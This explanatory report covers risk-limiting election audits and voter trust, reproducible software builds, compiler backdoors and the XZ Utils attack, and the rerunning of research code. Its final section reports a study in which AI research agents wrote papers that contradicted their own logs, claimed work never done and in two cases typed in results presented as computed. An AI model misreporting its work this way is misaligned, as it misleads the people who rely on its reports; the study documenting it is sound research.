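Many voting systems can report a total for each batch of ballots but can't match a record to a single sheet. With these systems, auditors draw whole batches, count them by hand and compare the totals. They also check that the batch totals add up to the reported result.

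The margin argument still works, but the errors could now be concentrated in a few batches. A batch can overstate the winner's lead by at most its own reported lead plus its number of ballots, which happens if every ballot was really for the loser. Adding these maximums over all batches gives the largest possible total error, and the outcome can be wrong only if the actual errors reach at least *m*/(1 + *m*) of that total. With a 12-point margin, that share is 10.7 per cent. If the outcome is wrong and the auditors select batches with probability proportional to their maximum error, each draw has at least a 10.7 per cent chance of picking a batch with errors. The chance that 27 draws all miss such batches is less than 5 per cent.

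The table gives approximate sample sizes for a two-candidate race with a 5 per cent risk limit. The ballot-polling figures are averages that assume the reported vote shares are correct, and the figures for both comparison methods assume that the auditors find no errors.

| Margin | Ballot polling | Ballot comparison | Batch comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 420 ballots | 52 ballots | 27 batches |
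| 5 points | 2,400 ballots | 124 ballots | 62 batches |
| 1 point | 60,000 ballots | 620 ballots | 300 batches |
| 0.3 points | 670,000 ballots | 2,100 ballots | 1,000 batches |

A batch can hold hundreds or thousands of ballots, so 27 batches may be far more work than 420 single ballots, but workers don't have to search through boxes for individual sheets. For Georgia's 2020 presidential race, which had a margin of about 0.3 points, VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) explains that the efficient way to complete the audit was to count all 41,881 batches. A full hand count qualifies as a risk-limiting audit because it leaves no sampling risk.

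Stark considers batch comparison wasteful even at wider margins. Georgia's November 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark (2023) calculates that his ONEAudit method would have needed about 1,300. ONEAudit gives every ballot in a batch the same artificial record, which is the batch's average vote. Auditors can then draw single ballots and compare them with that average, even if the machine reports only batch totals.

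### Methods for other kinds of election

BRAVO suits a simple contest between two candidates, but many elections have more candidates or use ranked ballots. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) introduced a general method, SHANGRLA, which turns the question of who won into a set of statements about averages. To compare candidates A and B, the audit gives each ballot a value of 1 if it is for A, 0 if it is for B and 1/2 if it is for neither. A beat B exactly when the average value is above 1/2. In a race with five candidates, the audit tests four such statements, one for each loser, and stops only when the evidence supports all of them. Assigning the values in other ways extends the method to ranked-choice voting and several forms of proportional representation.

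ALPHA, from Stark's 2022 paper, addresses some of BRAVO's limitations. BRAVO assumes that workers put each ballot back before drawing the next, and it cannot combine separate samples from different groups of ballots, which some state laws require. It also depends heavily on the winner's reported share. Suppose that share is 56 per cent but the true share is 52 per cent. BRAVO's bets assume 56 per cent, so the ratio tends to shrink even though the right candidate won, and officials would probably end up counting every ballot unnecessarily. ALPHA can adjust its estimate of the share as the ballots come in. Because each new bet uses only the ballots already drawn, the bets remain fair in a tie, and the risk limit still holds.

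### Texas and Georgia in November 2026

Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit after the election of 3 November 2026. The state announced the audit of the US Senate race in a notice published by The Gilmer Mirror, *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (2026). The Democrat, James Talarico, had beaten the Republican, Ken Paxton, by nearly 1.2 million votes, according to KWBU's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit* (2026), a margin of 12 points. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice on 18 November to choose the ballots, Radcliffe (2026) reported in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*.

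According to the state's notice, the requirement comes from two 2021 laws. Verified Voting says a law passed in 2025 set its present form and lets the secretary of state select more than one race. The Texas Election Code's *Risk-Limiting Audit* section (2026) requires every county that holds the election to take part. For a 12-point margin and a 5 per cent risk limit, a ballot-polling audit would need an average of fewer than two ballots from each of the state's 254 counties, so most of the work would be organising it. Counties were still reviewing ballots when Radcliffe's report appeared on 20 November. State law requires the secretary to publish the results within days of the audit's completion.

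Texas also has an older check, in which counties hand-count samples from selected races. Verified Voting notes that this check is not binding on the results. It can expose a faulty machine, but no rule requires a full count when the sample shows errors.

Georgia has to audit only one race after a general election. In 2022, Secretary of State Raffensperger chose his own, which he had won by 9.3 points, the widest margin of any statewide race. He declined to audit the much closer Senate race, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. A wide margin keeps the sample small, but few people had reason to doubt his result, and auditing it could not confirm the results of the other races. The state first audited two races after the May 2026 primary, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026).

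In November 2026 Georgia audited 20 contests, including statewide races and all 14 congressional contests, with a risk limit of 5 per cent. Raffensperger thought the audits weren't really needed but wanted the public to be sure, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). State employees rolled dice to select the random sample on 12 November, and the audits ended six days later. Workers counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). Because they checked some ballots for more than one contest, they made 1,539,171 checks, and 99.98 per cent of these matched the reported results.

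That leaves about 300 mismatches, which officials put down to the normal error of hand counting. The audit confirms a winner by comparing the discrepancies in that contest with the margin. The match rate alone isn't enough, since a mismatch of 0.02 per cent could matter in a close enough race. Raffensperger said that the audit gave voters "hard, mathematical proof that their vote is secure". An audit with a 5 per cent risk limit provides strong evidence about who won, but not proof, and it doesn't measure security in general.

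When an audit covers many contests, the 5 per cent limit can apply to each contest separately or to all of them together. If it applies separately and two outcomes are wrong, the chance that at least one goes uncorrected can be as high as 10 per cent. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* describes a stricter method, which applies one limit to all the contests. In its simplest version, auditors judge every error against the smallest margin of any contest on the ballot.

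### When the name doesn't fit the audit

Stark objects that some audits called risk-limiting don't limit the risk. In his 2020 paper, he argues that no audit of printouts from ballot-marking devices can limit it, because the devices can misprint votes. By this standard, Georgia's audits aren't risk-limiting, however carefully the counties count. *Auditing Elections* describes any audit that relies on an untrustworthy paper trail as "security theater".

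Raffensperger defended the process in May 2026, saying it was "designed to catch" any error big enough to change the outcome, according to News From The States. He is right about errors in scanning the ballots and adding up the votes, where the margin argument applies in full. For printing errors, his claim depends on voters having noticed them, and the mock election in Michigan suggests that few do. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a wrong outcome. Georgia's audits can limit the risk that a hand count of the paper would show a different winner, but not the risk that the voters chose somebody else, unless there is separate evidence that the paper is right.

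The definition also requires that a sample that fails to confirm the winner lead to a full count. Radcliffe reports that in Texas, a full hand recount "may ultimately be ordered if necessary". If officials were free to stop after such a sample, the audit would have no risk limit, whatever percentage they had announced. A sample is unlikely to fail in this way when the margin is as wide as Talarico's, so the rule will matter most when Texas first audits a close race.

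## Does a clean audit persuade people who doubted the result?

In *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count*, Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) concluded that the count was accurate. A year after the election, the Center for Election Innovation & Research (2021) surveyed 1,600 voters and found that many, especially Donald Trump's voters, still didn't trust the result. People can therefore doubt an audit that is right, and they may also believe one that was too weak to catch an error.

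### Winners trust the count more than losers do

People have more confidence in an election when their candidate wins it. The MIT Election Data and Science Lab calls this the "winner's effect", and the resulting difference in confidence between the two sides is called the winner-loser gap. Trump warned of voter fraud throughout his 2016 campaign. *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) summarises research finding that after he won, his supporters became more confident in elections and less inclined to believe that people had voted illegally, a change that did not require an audit.

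Persuading people who doubt a result is harder because most of them are on the losing side, and an audit that confirms the result also confirms that they lost.

### What changes when people read about an audit

In an early experiment by Traugott and Conrad (2012), people who learned that officials had audited an election trusted its results more. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) describe this finding in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence*, and then tried to find out which part of the news about an audit increases trust.

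The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 Americans. In the first experiment, everyone read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. One group read nothing else. The other three also read that audits had not changed the outcome. Two of those three also read that one state had found a difference in its vote total, which was 0.02 per cent for one group and 1 per cent for the other. Everyone then rated their confidence that the candidate with the most votes had won. The table shows how much higher confidence was in each of the other groups than in the group that read nothing about audits. The Republican figures are sums of coefficients in the paper's appendix.

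| What people read about the audits | Everyone | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| They did not change the outcome | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| The same, with a 0.02 per cent difference in one state | 0.060 | 0.10 |
| The same, with a 1 per cent difference in one state | 0.055 | 0.03 |

News of an audit had no measurable effect by itself, which doesn't fit well with Traugott and Conrad's result. Adding a number helped on only one of three questions, and only by about a sixth of a standard deviation (a common measure of how widely people's answers vary). It did not make people measurably more confident that the election was accurate and secure, or that officials had counted votes as the voters intended.

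Party made far more difference. Among people who read nothing about an audit, Democrats were about 0.45 more confident than Republicans that the right candidate had won. Some of that is the winner-loser gap, since the imaginary winner was a Democrat, and some is a more general distrust. Only 13 per cent of Republicans, but most Democrats, thought that officials miscount fewer than 1 in 100 ballots. The most effective version of the audit news moved Republicans less than a quarter of the way to where Democrats already were. The Republican figures are rough because each comes from a fraction of the sample, so the drop from 0.10 to 0.03 could be chance.

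The second experiment was a conjoint, in which people choose between two options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can see which features affect the choice. Each person saw three pairs of counties and, in each pair, picked the county whose election they trusted more. The counties differed in who had audited the vote, how many ballots the auditors had checked, how many discrepancies they had found, and what officials had done with the findings. Publishing the findings raised confidence most, and withholding them from the public lowered it most. People also preferred audits of 10 per cent of the ballots to audits of 1 per cent, and audits by an outside contractor to audits by state or local officials.

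The number of discrepancies an audit found had no consistent effect. Jaffe and colleagues tested only 0, 10 or 100 discrepancies, because real audits almost never find more than 100. Their conclusion that the conduct of an audit matters more than its findings therefore applies to audits that find little wrong.

The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence initial findings* describes a survey of more than 6,000 Americans in the last days before the 2024 election. Some saw a graphic about a real audit in one jurisdiction, and others saw a graphic about recycling. The audit graphics made people more confident in that jurisdiction's elections. Graphics explaining the steps of the audit raised confidence most, and those giving the results raised it least. But people's confidence in their own local elections, their state's or the nation's didn't change. If that holds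 elsewhere, an audit in Georgia can do little to reassure someone who distrusts the count in Arizona.

In *Election Transparency*, Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of presenting an audit to people who had voted in Florida in 2024. They surveyed 1,088 people through YouGov and 1,351 through Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants. One group read the audit report from their own county. Another explored an interactive dashboard for Leon County, with audit results and pictures of the ballots. A control group answered the questions without seeing either. The researchers' slides chart the effects without stating their size. The researchers conclude that seeing an audit "can increase voter confidence and format matters", and they think the interactive format shows promise. That is hard to judge because members of the team had built the dashboard, and because it covered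 Leon County for everybody, so the two groups saw different counties as well as different formats.

All these experiments took place in the United States. They measured confidence within minutes of the reading, so they can't show whether the effect lasts a week or survives a hostile news story. None of them tested Republicans who had just lost a real election. The Elections Group's survey closed the day before the 2024 election, and Case and colleagues ran theirs when Republicans had recently won both Florida and the presidency. Jaffe and colleagues presented Republicans with a hypothetical defeat, which involved no real candidate to be angry for and no claims that the election was stolen.

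### What politicians say about the count

Berlinski and colleagues tested the effects of unsupported voter fraud allegations. Shortly after the 2018 midterm elections, they showed each of 4,283 Americans one of four sets of tweets. The first set was unrelated to politics. The second contained four tweets in which prominent Republicans, including Trump, alleged voter fraud without evidence. The third contained eight such tweets. The fourth paired the four allegations with four corrections from news organisations.

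Four tweeted allegations lowered confidence in elections by 0.15 standard deviations, and eight lowered it by 0.17. Among Republicans, eight lowered it by 0.27. The overall drops are about as large as the largest gain from audits in the first experiment by Jaffe and colleagues, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different questions.

With the corrections added, confidence was still 0.09 below normal. The study was too small to tell whether the corrections reversed a third of the drop or none of it. Among Republicans they seem to have had almost no effect, since confidence fell by 0.18 with or without them. Republicans might give more weight to an audit, where people from both parties count paper in public, than to a fact-check from the Associated Press. But most voters never see the counting. They learn about an audit the way these people learned about the corrections,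 through a short message from somebody they may not trust.

In an experiment reported in *The Formation of Public Opinion Around Elections and Electoral Integrity* (Clark, 2021), people voted in a simulated election that supposedly used a new system for counting votes. Some then learned that their candidate had lost, and others read a message from a politician who called the system unfair. Losing lowered people's confidence, but the message lowered it more.

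*Tracking Attitudes About Voters' Confidence in Elections*, from the advocacy group States United, argues that if politicians can damage confidence by disputing a result, they should also be able to help by accepting one. After the 2024 election, officials who had spent years casting doubt on 2020 stopped doing so, and public confidence shifted. But the effect of their change is hard to separate from the winner's effect, which alone would have made their candidate's voters more confident after he won.

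### The doubters run their own count in Maricopa County

In 2021, people who doubted Joe Biden's win in Arizona got to choose who would review the vote in Maricopa County, where most Arizonans live. Biden had won the county by about 45,000 votes. The Republican leaders of the state Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a Florida cybersecurity company whose chief executive had shared claims that the election was stolen. Arizona Democrats quickly attacked the review as partisan. Observers sent by the state's Democratic secretary of state reported lax security and counting rules that changed during the review.

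Workers spent months counting about 2.1 million ballots by hand. The people behind the count had a strong motive to find a different winner, but in September 2021 the company reported 99 more votes for Biden than the official count and 261 fewer for Trump, which slightly increased Biden's winning margin.

In principle, nothing should persuade a doubter more than that hand count. But the company's report also questioned tens of thousands of ballots for other reasons, such as voters who seemed to have moved before the election. County officials replied that the company had misunderstood ordinary voting records. Trump dismissed news stories about the hand count and said the report had revealed enough fraudulent votes to change the outcome. The dispute had shifted from how officials counted the ballots to who had cast them, which a recount cannot determine.

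The survey by the Center for Election Innovation & Research came two months later and found that distrust among Trump's voters was still widespread. It covered the whole country, so it can't isolate the effect of the Arizona review, and some people in Arizona may well have changed their minds.

The Arizona review may have had more influence on whom people trust to do an audit. In the conjoint experiment by Jaffe and colleagues, Republicans and independents strongly preferred outside contractors, while Democrats trusted contractors less than they trusted officials. The researchers attribute this split to that review and a similar one in Wisconsin, both run by outsiders whom Republican politicians had hired. That is plausible, but nobody had asked the same questions before 2021, so the split could be older.

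### Texas critics ask for a full count

In the 2026 Texas Senate race, the Democrat James Talarico beat the Republican Ken Paxton by 12 points. When the state announced its audit of the race, Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, called it "worse than useless" because it would look at only a fraction of the votes. Joe Oltmann, an activist who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, said, "A dice roll is not an audit." He wanted a hand count of the whole race and every chain-of-custody record made public. Both objected to the method before the counties had reported their findings, so a clean result had little chance of satisfying them.

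Other people distrusted the result because the margin was so wide. Imani (2026), in *Paxton owes Texas voters an audit*, argues that Talarico could not have won without fraud, because he did much better than the polls had predicted and turnout was unusually high for a midterm. A surprising result is a fair reason to check the count, but it is not evidence of a miscount. Wide margins also pose a difficulty for any audit based on a sample, because they make the sample small and may be what made people suspicious.

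The Republican Party of Potter County, which includes the city of Amarillo, had already sued in federal court a week before the election, asking for a hand count of every paper ballot in Texas before officials certified the federal races. Rivas (2026) describes the complaint in *Texas county Republicans sue to block election certification unless every ballot is hand counted*, an article for Democracy Docket, a news site founded by a Democratic election lawyer. The party argued that hackers, or AI programs able to hide their activity, could alter a count without leaving a trace, and that the state's existing check covers too few ballots to catch them. It didn't allege that any machine had miscounted votes in the county.

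There are serious arguments for a full count. Most voters can't check the mathematics of a sample and have to trust experts, but anybody can follow people sorting paper into piles. A sample with a 5 per cent risk limit could also let a wrong result through, a risk that a careful count of every ballot removes. A full count of the federal races would check the House contests as well, which an audit of the Senate race doesn't cover. It would also have the best chance of exposing an attacker who had evaded every electronic test.

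The statistical reply to the critics is that even a small random sample would almost certainly expose fraud on the scale they suspect. To create a false 12-point lead, the machines would have had to misread at least 6 per cent of the ballots, or about 600,000 in Texas. If auditors drew 200 ballots at random and compared each with the machine's record of it, the chance of finding no misread ballots would be about 1 in 240,000. The odds are the same against a clever attacker, because auditors draw the sample only after the machines have recorded the votes.

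A full hand count would also introduce errors, an election security consultant told The Texas Tribune, according to The Dispute Index's *Texas GOP hand count lawsuit dismissed by Judge Kacsmaryk* (2026). With nearly 10 million ballots, even a very good hand count would differ from the machine count by thousands of votes, and people who distrust the result could cite every one. Something similar happened in the lawsuit after the election, when the party pointed to a preliminary discrepancy of just over 4,000 votes in Harris County, Rice (2026) reported in *Despite decisive losses, GOP lawsuit continues to seek hand count*. By then Alexander Hale, a Republican who had lost his race for a House seat in Houston by about 100,000 votes, had joined the suit. The discrepancy deserved an explanation, but it was too small to change the result of his race.

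The reply is strong on the Senate race but weaker on the rest. It doesn't address contests that nobody audited. It also doesn't meet Logan's other demand, for an investigation of whether the people who voted were eligible, though a full hand count wouldn't meet that either. Oltmann's request for custody records is the soundest part of the critics' case, because a sample and a full count both depend on the boxes holding the right ballots, and publishing the records would cost far less than counting every ballot.

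Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk dismissed the lawsuit on 24 November because the plaintiffs had not shown any injury of their own. He didn't decide whether Texas needs a hand count. The party said it was reviewing the order with its lawyers. Paxton had conceded on election night and congratulated Talarico (Birenbaum, 2026). Based on Clark's experiment, his concession may have mattered more to Republican voters than any audit finding could have.

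### Why a small sample worries people

Logan and Oltmann are activists, but many ordinary voters share their intuition about samples. In *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021) asked 105 US residents about an imaginary election with about 3 million votes. At first, 70 per cent said that a risk-limiting audit would increase their confidence in the result. The figure fell to 44 per cent when they learned that the auditors would check between 51 and 2,372 ballots, depending on the margin. Among the 23 Republicans, the number fell from 20 to 9. Nearly everyone who took a negative view said that the auditors would check too few ballots.

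Half of the people who suggested a sample size before seeing the real one wanted auditors to check at least 6.9 per cent of the ballots, or roughly 200,000. Only 5 of 83 people suggested a sample as small as the audit needed.

Dalela and colleagues suggest checking more ballots than the mathematics requires. Judging by their own data, a modest increase would probably not help much, because people who saw a sample of 2,000 were not measurably less put off than people who saw one of 100. Texas would have had to pull more than 600,000 ballots to match what the typical participant wanted. The researchers also suggest explaining the method to voters, which looks more practical and fits the Elections Group's finding that people respond to a clear account of the steps. That explanation needs testing with better wording, because the researchers told participants that the auditors were "99% certain"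 of the outcome, a common misreading of a 1 per cent risk limit, and some participants didn't believe it.

### Reassuring too easily, or feeding the doubt

A bad audit can reassure people as well as a good one if they judge it by how it looks, and some findings suggest they do. In the first experiment by Jaffe and colleagues, a 1 per cent discrepancy reassured people about as much as one of 0.02 per cent, although 1 per cent is about four times Biden's margin in Georgia in 2020. The Elections Group found that describing the process persuaded people more than giving the results. None of these studies tested whether people can tell a sound audit from a weak one, and Case and colleagues list the quality of audit reports as a topic for future research.

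Jaffe and colleagues interpret their result more charitably. They argue that people reasonably ignored the size of the discrepancy because they had learned that the audits left the outcome unchanged. That defence works only if the audits could have detected a wrong outcome. A county that recounts its ballots on the same misconfigured scanner can truthfully report that the outcome is unchanged, even if it is wrong.

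In the experiments, people who merely read a sentence saying that audits had taken place were, on average, no less confident than people who read nothing, so the results don't support the worry that every new check makes the public suspect a problem. But among respondents who knew least about politics, reading the same sentence lowered confidence that officials had counted votes as intended by 0.19, about three times the largest average gain in the table above. The researchers compared many subgroups, so this could be a fluke, but it is what one would expect if some people take an audit as a sign of fraud.

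Whether an audit raises suspicion probably depends on why it is taking place. Texas audited its Senate race because a law passed years earlier required it, so the audit didn't imply that anyone had done anything wrong. The Maricopa review began because politicians said that something had gone wrong, and when the hand count agreed with the official one, they turned to other accusations. None of these experiments compared a routine audit with one that somebody had demanded. Until researchers do, the case for auditing every election, even undisputed ones, rests on the common-sense assumption that people are unlikely to mistake a routine audit for an admission that officials were worried about the result.

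## How do strangers check software and scientific results by rerunning them?

Only a few people are allowed to handle the ballots in an election, so most voters have to trust someone else's report of the count. Software is easier for outsiders to check because anyone can copy it. If a program's source code (the text that programmers write) is public, a stranger can build the program from it and compare the result with the version everyone else has installed.

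### Building the same program twice

A compiler translates a program's source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that people install. Most users of free software download binaries that somebody else built. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk on Debian, a free operating system maintained largely by volunteers, Levsen (2026) pointed out that no one really knows how those binaries correspond to the source. An attacker who broke into the build machine could add a backdoor (a hidden way in) to the binary, and people reading the source would see nothing wrong.

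A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. The build environment includes the compiler and the exact version of every other tool involved. A stranger can then rebuild the program and check that the hash of the new file exactly matches the hash of the original. Because any number of outsiders can do this re-execution, they can "come to a consensus on whether a build was compromised", as Lamb (2025) writes in *free software activities in october 2025*.

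Most builds that fail the comparison do so for mundane reasons such as timestamps, which Levsen lists six times before any other common cause.

| What varies | How it gets into the binary | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the build | Tools write the current date into files and archives | Use the date of the last change to the source, or leave the date out |
| Order of files | Disks list the files in a folder in different orders, and archiving tools copy that order | Sort the files by name first |
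| Build path | The compiler records the folder it worked in | Remove the path, or always build in the same folder |
| Language and time zone | These settings change how tools sort names and write dates | Fix the settings in the build instructions |

Making a package reproducible can take only a small change. Debian's *reproducible builds*, an early planning page, describes a demonstration package called "hello". Its maintainers could make the contents of its archives reproducible by replacing the compression command "gzip" with "gzip -n", which leaves out the file's name and timestamp. The hard part was making such fixes across tens of thousands of packages. In the first mass rebuild, in September 2013, 24 per cent of Debian's packages were reproducible, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). The share had passed 80 per cent by January 2015, Edge (2015) reported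 in *Lots of progress for Debian's reproducible builds*.

In May 2026, Levsen gave a figure of 97.2 per cent for the coming release, Debian 14, on ordinary PCs. On two less common types of processor, the figure was about 91 per cent. Reproducible Builds, the project behind much of this work, publishes online the results of an older test, which gives 95.4 per cent for PCs. The older test is stricter because it deliberately varies the conditions under which each package is built, to find out what can change the result. The newer test repeats Debian's own build as closely as possible and compares the outcome with the file that Debian distributes. That makes it easier to pass, but it is also the test that could expose a tampered download.

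Levsen helps run the newer test and doesn't want people to rely on him. One of his slides reads, "Because do you really want to put all your trust in me???" Five or six groups were running such rebuilding servers for Debian at the time, and he asked for more.

On 9 May 2026 Debian began to block new packages that can't be reproduced from entering "testing", the staging area for its next release (Debian, *bits from the release team*, 2026). It also blocks new versions of packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Older packages that have never passed can stay for now, and maintainers can ask for an exception, though Gevers (2026), in a follow-up message, *Re*, hopes that the number of exceptions will fall. The last few per cent of packages that can't be reproduced matter despite their small number. They would be good places to hide an attack, because nobody learns anything from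 one more mismatch in a package that has never matched.

A package that can be reproduced once may not be reproducible later. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported that researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app catalogue F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible. They rebuilt 83 per cent, and 94 per cent of those were still identical, or about 78 per cent overall. Missing dependencies, which are other software needed to build an app, caused 76 per cent of the failed rebuilds. Anyone who wants a rerun to be possible in five years therefore has to archive that software as well as the app's source code.

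### Thompson's corrupted compiler

Reproducible builds leave one shared component unchecked. Ken Thompson, who helped to create the Unix operating system, described the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers usually write a compiler in the language that it translates, and they build each new version with the previous one. An attacker can exploit this in three steps:

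1. Add code to the compiler that checks whether it is translating the computer's login program. If so, it inserts a backdoor that accepts a secret password.
2. Add more code that checks whether the compiler is translating its own source. If so, it inserts both additions into the new compiler.
3. Build this compiler, install the binary, and delete both additions from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, so reading it will never reveal the two additions. But anyone who builds a new compiler has to use the corrupted binary, which puts both back.

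Rebuilding doesn't reveal a backdoor inserted by a corrupted compiler. Everyone who follows the build instructions exactly will use the same compiler, so they could all get the same hash and the same backdoor. This is a common-mode failure, like the two scanners that shared a settings file with the candidates' names swapped. Requiring every rebuilder to use an identical environment helps spread the backdoor.

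### Wheeler's second compiler

David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, worked out a way to detect Thompson's attack, called diverse double-compiling. He published it in 2005 and developed it further in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The method needs a second compiler with a different origin, which can translate the source of the first. Call the suspect compiler's binary *A*, its published source *s*, and the second compiler *T*. The check then runs as follows:

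1. Translate *s* with *A*. The result should be identical to *A*. If it isn't, the build is not reproducible and the later steps won't mean much.
2. Translate *s* with *T*, and call the result *B*. The bytes of *B* will differ from those of *A*, because two compilers rarely choose the same machine instructions. But *B* should do the same job as *A*, since both are supposed to be translations of *s*.
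3. Translate *s* again, this time with *B*, and call the result *C*.
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* is honest, *C* and *A* are identical, because *A* and *B* do the same thing and so produce the same bytes from the same source. *T* affected the bytes of *B*, but it doesn't affect the output of the second translation.

If *A* contains Thompson's additions, it still passes step 1 because it reinserts them. In step 2, however, *T* is independent of *A* and doesn't add them, so *B* and *C* are both clean. *C* therefore doesn't match *A*, which exposes the corrupted compiler.

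*T* can be slow, have bugs that don't affect this job, and even contain a backdoor. To fool the check, it would need a trap made for this particular source code, and that trap would have to insert exactly the same additions as the one in *A*. The verifier can also choose *T* long after the attacker has finished, and can repeat the check with a third or fourth compiler. The draft voting standard that Rivest and Wack criticised lacked this advantage, because the manufacturer would have chosen both systems in advance.

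Wheeler tried the method on real compilers. The binary of GCC, a widely used free compiler, matched when he used Intel's compiler as the second one. The check also caught a Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted for research. An early attempt with a small C compiler failed at first because of ordinary bugs, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove sabotage. A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source, but somebody still has to read the source to check that the compiler is safe.

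### The XZ Utils backdoor

In March 2024 an attack through the source itself nearly succeeded. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that almost every Linux system includes. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had done useful work on it for more than two years and had become one of its maintainers. Jia Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many servers through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Some distributions had already put these versions into their test releases.

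Rebuilding would not have caught the backdoor, because anyone who took the official source archive and followed the instructions would have got the same backdoored binary as everyone else. As Levsen notes in his slides, insecure software remains insecure when people build it reproducibly. Diverse double-compiling wouldn't have helped either, since the compilers were working correctly.

Comparing two versions of the source could have helped. The attack code was disguised as damaged test files in the project's public Git repository, where developers keep the history of their work. But the script that unpacked this code during a build was only in the release archives that distributions download. Anyone who built the program from both the repository and the archive would have got two different results.

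Release archives often differ from a project's repository, usually harmlessly, because developers routinely add automatically generated files to them. Reproducible Builds (2024) reported that in May 2024 a developer known as kpcyrd examined a release of zsh, a popular command-line program. Several Linux distributions had the same source code for it, but that code did not match the project's Git repository. A check that flagged every such difference would make the one that mattered hard to find. Jia Tan could also have put the script in the repository, though another developer would have been more likely to notice it there.

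Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor without comparing builds. He was trying to find out why logins on his test machine were taking half a second longer than usual.

### Rerunning published research code

Scientists increasingly publish the code behind their results, so in principle a stranger can rerun an analysis just as Debian's volunteers rebuild a package. But most published code fails before anyone can compare results. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) ran more than 9,000 files written in the statistical language R, from over 2,000 datasets in the Harvard Dataverse archive. On the first attempt, 74 per cent of the files stopped with an error. After an automatic clean-up of common problems, 56 per cent still did.

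That study tested only whether the code ran. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2024) also compared the results. A Jupyter notebook is a document that stores code together with its output, so a new result can be compared with the original. Samuel and Mietchen tried to rerun every Python notebook in their collection that listed the software it needed.

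| Stage | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Attempted | 15,817 |
| All the listed software could be installed | 10,388 |
| Ran to the end without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

Fewer than 6 per cent of the notebooks passed every stage, but 73 per cent of those that ran to the end gave the same results. The Android apps showed a milder version of this pattern. Most failures were due to something missing, such as a data file or an old version of a library, and are very weak evidence about whether the published finding is right. Both studies also relied on automatic attempts. A person who spent an afternoon on the code or emailed its author could have got more of it to run.

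A rerun that gives the published number can still be wrong, because it uses the authors' data and code and repeats any mistake in either. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential finding that economies shrank slightly, by 0.1 per cent a year on average, when public debt was above 90 per cent of national income. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, tried to reach the same figure from public data and couldn't. He then obtained their spreadsheet and found, among other problems, that one formula left out five countries. Herndon and two colleagues calculated average growth of 2.2 per cent instead. Most of the gap came from disputed choices about which years to include and how to weight them. Reinhart and Rogoff defended those choices but admitted the error in the formula. Herndon discovered the problem because he had first tried to reproduce the result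 independently, whereas recalculating the original spreadsheet would have returned the same wrong average.

Collecting new data is an even harder test. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies with new participants. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had reported a statistically significant result, compared with 36 per cent of the repeats. Rerunning the original analyses could not have shown this, because any chance patterns in the old data would have appeared each time. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the first result was a fluke, though, since the second team may have done something differently.

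### What a finished paper hides

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, can now run experiments and write them up as papers. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether these papers describe what the agents did. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, several US national laboratories and other institutions, asked scientists to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, producing 135 submissions. Each agent had to submit its code and execution logs with its paper, and was told in advance that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry.

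An AI judge compared each paper with these records, and 114 of the 135 failed its integrity check. In 90 submissions, the paper didn't match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed. Many submissions had several of these faults. Only two involved outright faking, in which an agent typed a result into its code and presented it as computed.

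Someone reading only the paper would miss most of these defects. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined the judge's explanations and found, for example, one paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine. Like *Into the Unknown*, the review standard in *FARS* (2026), which describes an AI system that wrote 166 papers, calls for reviewers to compare each manuscript with its code, logs and raw output.

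In one case that Lee and colleagues traced, an agent's check shared a fault with the work it was checking. The agent, Claude Fable 5, planned to test four methods at two settings, but the script that launched its experiments left out all four runs at one of the settings. The agent then wrote a program to confirm that every run had finished, but it took the list of expected runs from the same script, so the program reported 41 out of 41 runs and missed the four that were left out.

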